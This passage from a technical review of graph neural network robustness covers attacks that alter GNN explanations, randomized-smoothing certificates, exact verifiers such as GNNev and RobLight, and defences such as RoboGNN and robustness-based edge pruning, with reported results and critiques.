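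$$s=\max(2a,\,2b,\,2.2e)+0.5c+0.5d-1.5$$

The score rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so the prediction stays the same. With a size penalty of 0.3, GNNExplainer's best explanation was $a$ or $b$ before the edit, with a loss of 0.77, and is $e$ after it, with a loss of 0.70. The edit replaces the whole explanation, but both explanations are correct because each edge alone is enough to preserve the prediction. The smallest set whose deletion flips the prediction also changes from $\{a,b\}$ to $\{a,b,e\}$.

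Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, searched for such edits in trained GCNs. Let $S$ be the set of edges in the original explanation and $S'$ the set after the attack. They maximize the share of the original explanation that disappears,

$$\frac{|S\setminus S'|}{|S|}$$

which they call the overlap ratio, although it is 0 when the explanations are identical and 1 when they have no edge in common. The attack can't delete any edge in $S$, which would be a trivial way to change the explanation. It must also preserve the predicted class, stay within a budget and pass a test on the degree distribution that is even stricter than Nettack's.

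Their stronger attack estimates how much the explainer benefits from keeping the original edges:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\mathcal L\big(M_S=0\big)-\mathcal L\big(M_S=\beta_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the explainer's loss, $M_S$ is the mask value given to every edge in $S$, and the $\beta_i$ are several values up to 1. The attack searches for insertions and deletions that make this benefit small. It then tries different splits of the budget between insertions and deletions, runs the explainer on each graph, and keeps the graph with the largest change.

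The table gives the average percentage of the original explanation that disappeared. The attack budget was 2 edges for the molecules and 10 edges for a large graph of Amazon products. The molecules come from a set of 4,337, each labelled by whether it causes mutations. GSAT is a GNN explainer that uses random attention to learn which edges to keep.

| Explainer | Molecules: random edits | Attack | Products: random edits | Attack |
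|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6 | 64.8 | 21.1 | 42.2 |
| PGExplainer | 44.7 | 64.8 | 7.7 | 36.1 |
| GSAT | 26.1 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 31.9 |

Even two random edits replaced a third of GNNExplainer's explanation for a molecule. Some of this change may be noise, since GNNExplainer can give quite different rankings when restarted on the same graph. Choosing the largest change from several explainer runs would also favour noisier runs. Rerunning each explainer on the unaltered graph would show how large the noise is.

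Noise can't explain all of the change, though. Li, Pang and colleagues also tested the altered graphs on an explainer that ranks edges by their gradients, which has no random start. On the molecules, 53.5 per cent of its explanation disappeared after the attack, compared with 17.7 per cent after random edits.

### When the correct explanation is known

The share of edges replaced doesn't show whether the new explanation is worse. To measure that, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, used seven synthetic graphs with known explanations. Their attack, GXAttack, knows both the GCN and PGExplainer in full. It maximizes

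$$\sum_c P(c\mid G)\log P(c\mid\hat G)+\beta\big(1-\cos(M,\hat M)\big)$$

The first term keeps the class probabilities close to their original values. The second lowers the cosine similarity between the explainer's edge scores $\hat M$ on the altered graph and the original scores $M$, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The search gives each possible edge flip a probability, much like projected gradient descent.

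They measured explanation accuracy by the Jaccard index, the number of edges shared by the explanation and the correct answer divided by the number in either. The explanation consisted of the top 25 per cent of edges. On a synthetic graph of about 300 nodes, the results were:

| Change to the graph | Edges flipped | Explanation accuracy | Cosine similarity | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
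| None | 0 | 0.641 | – | – |
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.975 | 0.2% |
| Random flips anywhere | 15 | 0.638 | 0.945 | 1.1% |
| Random rewiring near the target | 16 | 0.045 | 0.941 | 19.9% |

By cosine similarity, GXAttack changed the explanation less than random flips did, but it caused almost all the loss in explanation accuracy. A high similarity score therefore does not guarantee that an explanation still contains the right edges. Across all seven graphs, GXAttack lowered explanation accuracy by between 0.09 and 0.27 with an average of 3 to 7 flips. The predicted classes barely changed, but the probability of the original class shifted by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so some margins probably changed considerably.

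The attack also lowered the accuracy of explainers it wasn't designed for. In a separate run on the same graph, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell 44 per cent, from 0.711 to 0.397. But the accuracy of an explainer that picks edges at random also fell 44 per cent, from 0.170 to 0.096. On the six graphs in this test, PGExplainer lost 30 to 46 per cent of its accuracy and the random explainer lost 21 to 44 per cent.

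An attack can't mislead a random explainer, so much of the drop may come from the measure. An added edge can bring a whole new neighbourhood within range of the target. The top 25 per cent then includes more edges, while the correct explanation stays the same size, so the Jaccard index falls. Random flips elsewhere in the graph would rarely have this effect, which would explain why they seemed harmless. PGExplainer lost more than the random explainer on five of the six graphs, which is some evidence that the attack misleads it.

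### Explanations as maps of vulnerable edges

These results are a reason to recompute an explanation whenever the graph changes, if the explanation is used to decide which edges to protect. People who can edit the graph may also be able to influence which edges appear important. They don't need to know the explainer's exact loss. With a substitute loss, the attack by Li, Pang and colleagues still replaced 42.5 per cent of GNNExplainer's edges on the molecules, though random edits replaced 34.6 per cent.

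An explainer is often unnecessary for measuring the effects of single deletions when the model's weights are fixed. If 40 edges can affect the target, deleting each in turn takes 40 runs of the model and gives the exact effects. By comparison, Arike trained GNNExplainer for 100 steps per prediction, and Chanda and colleagues used 200. Each step runs the model and computes a gradient. An explainer can save time in larger neighbourhoods, or when it is trained once and used for many predictions, like PGExplainer.

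A filter could save far more computation when searching for sets of edges. Forty edges form 91,390 sets of four, while the top ten form only 210. But the filter may drop an edge like $b$, which looks unnecessary only because $a$ is present. Deleting the first explanation's edges and then explaining the prediction again reduces this risk. In the original four-edge example with the larger size penalty, the first explanation is $a$ or $b$, and the second is the other. Deleting both flips the prediction. With the smaller penalty, the two rounds delete all four edges. Restoring every edge that can return without undoing the flip then leaves only $a$ and $b$ deleted.

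Even this procedure covers only existing edges, so it can't find the insertions that flipped most predictions in the single-edge experiment on Cora.

Another way to test an explanation is to attack the rest of the graph. Li, Geisler and colleagues describe a measure, OAR, that scores an explanation by how hard it is to flip the prediction while leaving the explanation's edges intact. If a small change elsewhere flips the prediction, the explanation leaves out a vulnerability. In practice, OAR uses random changes instead of an optimized attack, so a good score doesn't rule out a damaging change that wasn't sampled.

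The comparison of counterfactual explainers by Villia and colleagues comes closer to testing whether explainers recover the worst set, because it included exhaustive search, but it left out GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. One could test these two in the same way by deleting the one, two and three edges that each ranks highest, then dividing each drop in margin by the largest drop that exhaustive search finds for the same number of deletions.

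## Proving that no small change flips a prediction

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) stresses that a failed attack doesn't imply robustness. A certificate establishes robustness by showing that no permitted set of changes within the budget flips the prediction, including masked pairs like $a$ and $b$ in the four-edge example. Certificates can be obtained by randomizing the graph or by solving the worst-case problem exactly.

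### A majority vote over random deletions

Randomized smoothing turns a trained GNN $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To classify a target, $g$ uses the predictions that $f$ makes when each edge of the graph is deleted independently with probability $p$. The prediction of $g$ is the class $c$ that $f$ predicts most often over all random deletions, and $q$ is the probability that $f$ predicts $c$ after a random deletion.

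Now suppose an attacker deletes a set $S$ of $r$ edges. The random deletions would have removed all of $S$ anyway with probability $p^r$. In those cases, the remaining graph has the same distribution as a random graph drawn after the attack. If $q_S$ is the vote for $c$ after the attack, and $b$ is the vote for $c$ when at least one edge of $S$ survives, then

$$q=p^r\,q_S+(1-p^r)\,b$$

Since $b$ can't exceed 1,

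$$q_S\ \ge\ \frac{q-(1-p^r)}{p^r}$$

With two classes, $c$ still wins if $q_S>1/2$. This is certain if

$$q>1-\frac{p^r}{2}$$

With more classes, the condition is still sufficient but stricter than necessary. It depends on how many edges are deleted, not which ones, so one calculation covers every set of $r$ edges.

The same noise also gives a certificate for insertions. If an attacker adds $r$ edges, the random deletions remove all of them with probability $p^r$, so the vote for $c$ is at least $p^rq$ afterwards. It stays above one half if $q>1/(2p^r)$. With $p=0.8$, the thresholds are:

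| Edges changed | Vote needed for deletions | Vote needed for insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.795 | impossible |

A vote of 0.70 therefore guarantees that the prediction survives any two deletions, but not any three. After two, at least 53 per cent of the vote still goes to $c$, but after three the guaranteed share is only 41 per cent. Three deletions may still leave the prediction unchanged, since the bound is calculated for the least favourable classifier that could have produced the vote.

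The certificate applies to $g$, not $f$. In the four-edge example, $f$ predicts class 1 exactly when $a$ or $b$ is present, so the vote for class 1 is $1-p^2$. With $p=0.8$ this is 0.36, so $g$ predicts the other class even though $f$ predicts class 1 on the intact graph. With $p=0.4$ the vote is 0.84, which is above the threshold for one deletion (0.80) but below the threshold for two (0.92). The certificate therefore covers one deletion but not two, and two deletions can in fact change the prediction, because deleting $a$ and $b$ reduces the vote to zero.

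Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use $g$ and take a vote for every prediction. How $f$ classifies the intact graph hardly affects the vote, because $f$ rarely receives that graph. With 20 edges and $p=0.8$, random deletion leaves them all in place about once in $10^{14}$ draws. A high $p$ lowers the thresholds, but at $p=0.8$ $f$ receives only a fifth of the edges on average and may classify less accurately.

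### How many votes to sample

Computing $q$ exactly would mean running $f$ on every subgraph, so in practice we estimate it from a random sample of subgraphs. The sample's share may be too high by chance, so the certificate must use a lower confidence bound instead. Wang, Pang and Dong use the standard bound in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*. If $N_c$ of $N$ samples vote for $c$, the bound at confidence $1-\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $N_c$ and $N-N_c+1$.

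For 700 votes out of 1,000, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.675, just below the 0.68 needed to cover two deletions, so the certificate covers only one. For 7,000 votes out of 10,000, the bound is about 0.692, and the certificate covers two. The confidence level applies to each target separately, so if someone certifies 1,000 targets this way, an average of up to 50 bounds may be too high.

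### Encoding the worst case as constraints

Exact verification needs no noise and applies to the trained GNN itself. Liu and colleagues built a verifier called GNNev, which describes a successful attack as a list of constraints:

1. Every edge that may change has a variable that is 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The sum of these variables is at most the budget. There can also be a limit for each node.
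3. Equations for each layer determine every node's vector from the edge variables. A deleted edge contributes nothing, and if the layer takes a mean, the divisor changes too, as in structural deletion.
4. Some other class scores at least as high as the predicted class.

GNNev passes the constraints to a mixed-integer solver, which handles both whole-number and real variables. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of them, the changed edges are an attack. If it proves that no such values exist, the prediction is robust.

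The solver avoids trying every set by calculating bounds, the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Consider the version of the four-edge score with one nonlinear unit:

$$s=0.5+0.5c+0.5d-2\max(0,\,1-a-b)$$

With a budget of one, at least one of $a$ and $b$ remains, so $1-a-b$ is at most 0 and the unit outputs 0. At least one of $c$ and $d$ also remains, so $s$ is at least 1.0. These bounds are enough to prove that the prediction is robust.

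With a budget of two, $1-a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, so the unit may be on or off. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains that only units whose input bounds straddle zero need an extra binary variable, so tighter bounds make the problem smaller. Bounding the terms of $s$ separately now gives −1.5, but reaching that value would require deleting all four edges, and the real minimum is −0.5. The bound doesn't settle the question, so the solver splits the problem into two branches. In the branch that keeps $a$, $s$ is at least 0.5, so the solver can discard that branch. In the branch that deletes $a$, deleting $b$ as well flips the prediction.

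GNNev calculates bounds that take the budget into account. For a three-layer GNN with mean aggregation on Cora, this reduced the average gap between the upper and lower bounds in the last layer from 66.0 to 41.6. GNNev also adds the layers to the problem one at a time, starting from the output. If the bounds on the earlier layers already rule out a flip, it doesn't need to encode the much larger neighbourhood further out.

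### What the solvers can handle

Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on three-layer GNNs with sum aggregation and limited each case to 300 seconds. MUTAG and ENZYMES are collections of small molecular graphs, averaging 18 and 33 nodes. The task is to classify whole graphs, and the attacker can only delete edges. Each entry gives the number of robust predictions followed by the number of cases solved.

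| Data | Cases | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,544 / 2,708 | 2,404 / 2,708 | 2,259 / 2,708 | 2,251 / 2,708 | 2,251 / 2,708 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 3,160 / 3,312 | 3,081 / 3,312 | 3,010 / 3,308 | 2,990 / 3,308 | 2,980 / 3,295 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 6 / 188 | 6 / 185 | 4 / 148 | 0 / 136 | 0 / 136 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 582 / 600 | 399 / 495 | 43 / 152 | 9 / 210 | 2 / 544 |

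Whole-graph predictions are harder to verify because every node contributes to the output. On ENZYMES, GNNev solved 152 cases with a budget of 5 but 544 with a budget of 50, probably because a large budget makes an attack easy to find.

The citation graphs look more robust in this table than they are. To match an older verifier, SCIP-MPNN, the test checked only whether deletions could switch a prediction to one particular other class, although Cora has six other classes for each prediction. The graphs were also directed, so a node with no incoming edges is automatically robust to deletions.

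GNNev can also work with much larger graphs if the target's neighbourhood is small. Liu and colleagues verified predictions on a graph of 11,944 Amazon users with 351,216 edges, and on a graph of 45,954 Yelp reviews. From each graph, they sampled 1,000 correctly classified nodes that had 2 to 200 nodes within three hops. To test insertions, they allowed only one randomly chosen new edge into each node. The proofs are exact for those candidates but don't cover the millions of other possible insertions.

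*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaces the general solver with RobLight, a search designed for GNNs. At each step, some edges have a fixed status and the others are undecided. RobLight first runs the GNN with the undecided edges as they are in the original graph. If the prediction flips, it has found an attack. Otherwise it computes bounds on the class scores, and stops searching that branch if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) If the prediction doesn't flip and the bounds don't rule out an attack, RobLight picks an undecided edge near the target and tries both options.

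The problem is NP-complete, so the search can still take exponential time, but in practice it is much faster than full enumeration. On Cora cases that even an unoptimized version could solve, a search over $n$ deletable edges took about $2^{0.29(n+1)}$ steps on average. For 40 edges, that is roughly 3,800 steps, compared with 2.2 trillion for full enumeration.

Lu and colleagues compared the tools on four-layer GNNs with sum aggregation and budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions. This time, the tools checked whether the prediction could change to any other class. RobLight solved 10,826 of the 10,832 cases on Cora and GNNev solved 8,122, again with a limit of 300 seconds. Solved cases took an average of 0.22 seconds with RobLight and 23 seconds with GNNev. When only one other class was checked, RobLight found 84 per cent of its solved cases on Cora robust. The share fell to 63 per cent when all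 other classes were checked, which suggests how much the one-class test overstates robustness.

Both tools cover sum, max and mean aggregation, but not the degree normalization of a GCN. RobLight handles only edge changes, whereas GNNev also handles changes to node features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster, but note that it can't produce a proof that other software can check.

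*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) studies small changes to the numerical inputs instead of edge removals. On a power-grid benchmark, its method verified 54.5 per cent of nodes when inputs could change by 0.02 on a normalized scale, but only 2.2 per cent at 0.05 and none at 0.1. The unverified nodes may still be safe, and the paper suggests that tighter verification methods might help verify more of them.

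### The smallest number of deletions that flips each prediction

RobLight can also find the largest budget at which each prediction remains robust. Allowing one more deletion is enough to flip the prediction, so the smallest counterfactual set is one larger than that budget. The table groups nodes by the size of this set for four-layer GNNs, with a limit of 600 seconds per node.

| Graph and aggregation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | Robust | Timed out |
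|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 580 | 349 | 172 | 94 | 49 | 1,447 | 17 |
| Cora, max | 529 | 330 | 178 | 82 | 51 | 1,520 | 18 |
| Cora, mean | 535 | 356 | 212 | 97 | 84 | 1,422 | 2 |
| CiteSeer, sum | 521 | 206 | 87 | 40 | 44 | 2,388 | 26 |

With sum aggregation on Cora, deletions can flip 1,244 predictions, and 664 of them require at least two deletions, so testing one edge at a time would miss more than half. Some of the 664 may involve masked edges, but the counts don't show how many. A prediction can also require two deletions without any masking, for example when each deletion removes 60 per cent of the margin.

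### Certified budgets as vulnerability scores

Wang and colleagues used certificates to improve attacks. They compute a certified budget $K$ for each node by randomized smoothing and give the node a weight of

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{aK}}$$

in the attack loss, where $a$ is a constant. With $a=1$, a node with $K=0$ has a weight of 0.50, and one with $K=3$ has a weight of 0.05. An ordinary gradient attack with this loss then spends most of its budget on nodes with weak certificates.

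To attack a model that will be retrained, they treat training and prediction as one function. They train a new GNN on each of 20 noisy graphs and combine their predictions by vote. The certified budget then also covers the effect of retraining.

The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora after attacks that changed up to 20 per cent of the edges. Minmax, like Metattack, attacks the training graph.

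| Node weights | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Minmax | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 74 | 62 | 68 |
| Random | 75 | 77 | 65 | 72 |
| Based on degree | 70 | 72 | 61 | 66 |
| Based on centrality | 70 | 73 | 60 | 66 |
| Based on certified budget | 66 | 70 | 55 | 62 |

Certified budgets clearly work better here than degree or centrality. But Wang and colleagues didn't test weights based on the ordinary margin, which takes one run of the model to compute instead of 200 noisy ones. The certificate may do little more than identify predictions that were already close to flipping.

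The noise is also severe. It flips the status of each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.001. Applied to every pair in Cora, it would delete about 5 of the graph's 5,429 edges and insert about 3,660 new ones. The certificate therefore describes a classifier that sees far more random edges than the GCN under attack, but it still seems to rank the targets usefully.

A certified budget measures how easily a target's prediction can flip, so it helps to decide which predictions to check. Finding the edges that would flip a prediction requires a further search.

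### Guarantees for a given set of links

*Robo GNN*, by Guan, Ma and Wu, introduces RoboGNN, which searches for edges to protect. The user supplies a set $E_p$ of edges that might change, a budget $B$, a set of target nodes and a fraction $\theta$. The model passes if at least a fraction $\theta$ of the targets keep their correct labels no matter which edges in $E_p$ change, up to $B$ of them. If it doesn't pass, RoboGNN looks for a small set of edges $L$ to protect, so that the condition holds when only the remaining edges in $E_p$ can change. RoboGNN can also retrain the model and modify the graph.

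The verification is designed for GNNs that first compute class scores $Z$ for each node and then average them using PageRank weights $\pi(v)$. For target $v$ with true class $y$, the worst-case margin against class $k$ is

$$\min_{G'}\ \pi_{G'}(v)^\top\big(Z_{:,y}-Z_{:,k}\big)$$

over all permitted graphs $G'$. Changing links alters only the weights if $Z$ is computed from the features alone. To decide which link to protect, RoboGNN takes a target that fails the test, changes every unprotected link except one, and computes the worst-case margin. It repeats this for each nearby link and protects the one that leaves the highest margin.

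This procedure can find edges that single deletions miss. In the four-edge example, deleting everything except $a$ leaves a score of 0.5, while deleting everything except $c$ leaves −1.0. The procedure would therefore protect $a$ or $b$, although each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Protecting either one ensures that the prediction stays the same whichever of the other three edges are deleted.

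The guarantee covers only the links in $E_p$, so a new edge outside this set could still flip any of the predictions. In the experiments on Cora, the set contained 1,650 links, compared with about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and the goal was to protect 95 per cent of the targets against 177 changes. Guan and colleagues chose the links by random-walk sampling, so they assumed rather than showed that these links were vulnerable.

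The guarantee also depends on finding the true worst case. Guan and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard, but say that their iterative search converges to the optimal changes. They also approximate the PageRank matrix to save time. If the search or the approximation misses a damaging change, the result shows only that one attempt to flip the prediction failed.

RoboGNN raised a GCN's accuracy from 44.1 to 76.7 per cent on a version of Cora in which attacks had changed up to 30 per cent of the edges. This gain combines the effects of retraining, repairing the graph and protecting links. In a separate test, protecting 100 links instead of 20 raised accuracy from about 51 to 57 per cent.

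### Pruning edges by a robustness score

Another approach is to delete suspicious edges before anyone attacks. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, scores every edge by comparing two graphs. (This is a different Wang from the one who developed the certificate-based attack.) One is the original graph, and the other joins each node to the nodes with the most similar hidden vectors in a trained GNN. The score of the edge between $u$ and $v$ is

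$$\sum_i \zeta_i\,\big(v_i(u)-v_i(v)\big)^2$$

where the $\zeta_i$ and $v_i$ are the largest eigenvalues and the corresponding eigenvectors of a matrix built from both graphs. Edges score high if they join nodes that are close in the original graph but far apart in the hidden vectors. Wang removes the 20 per cent of edges with the highest scores and trains a new GNN on what remains.

The reported results cover only a two-layer GCN on CiteSeer. Pruning lowered its accuracy from 68.4 to 66.2 per cent before any attack. Wang then added up to 678 edges between nodes of different classes and ran both trained models without retraining them:

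| Added edges | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| about 15% (the maximum) | 66.2 | 66.3 |

Accuracy on the pruned graph changed less, but it exceeded accuracy on the original graph only under the strongest attack, by 0.1 points, or one of the 1,000 test papers. Even that attack was weak. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, although the attack added roughly one edge per correctly classified test paper. By contrast, in the exhaustive single-edge experiment, one well-chosen insertion could flip most predictions on CiteSeer.

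Wang's method provides no guarantee, because the score doesn't bound the effect of any edge change. An attacker who knew about the pruning could also choose different edges. Wang didn't compare this pruning with removing 20 per cent of the edges at random, so the results don't show that the score identifies especially vulnerable edges. A more direct test would be to compute certified budgets for the test nodes before and after both kinds of pruning.
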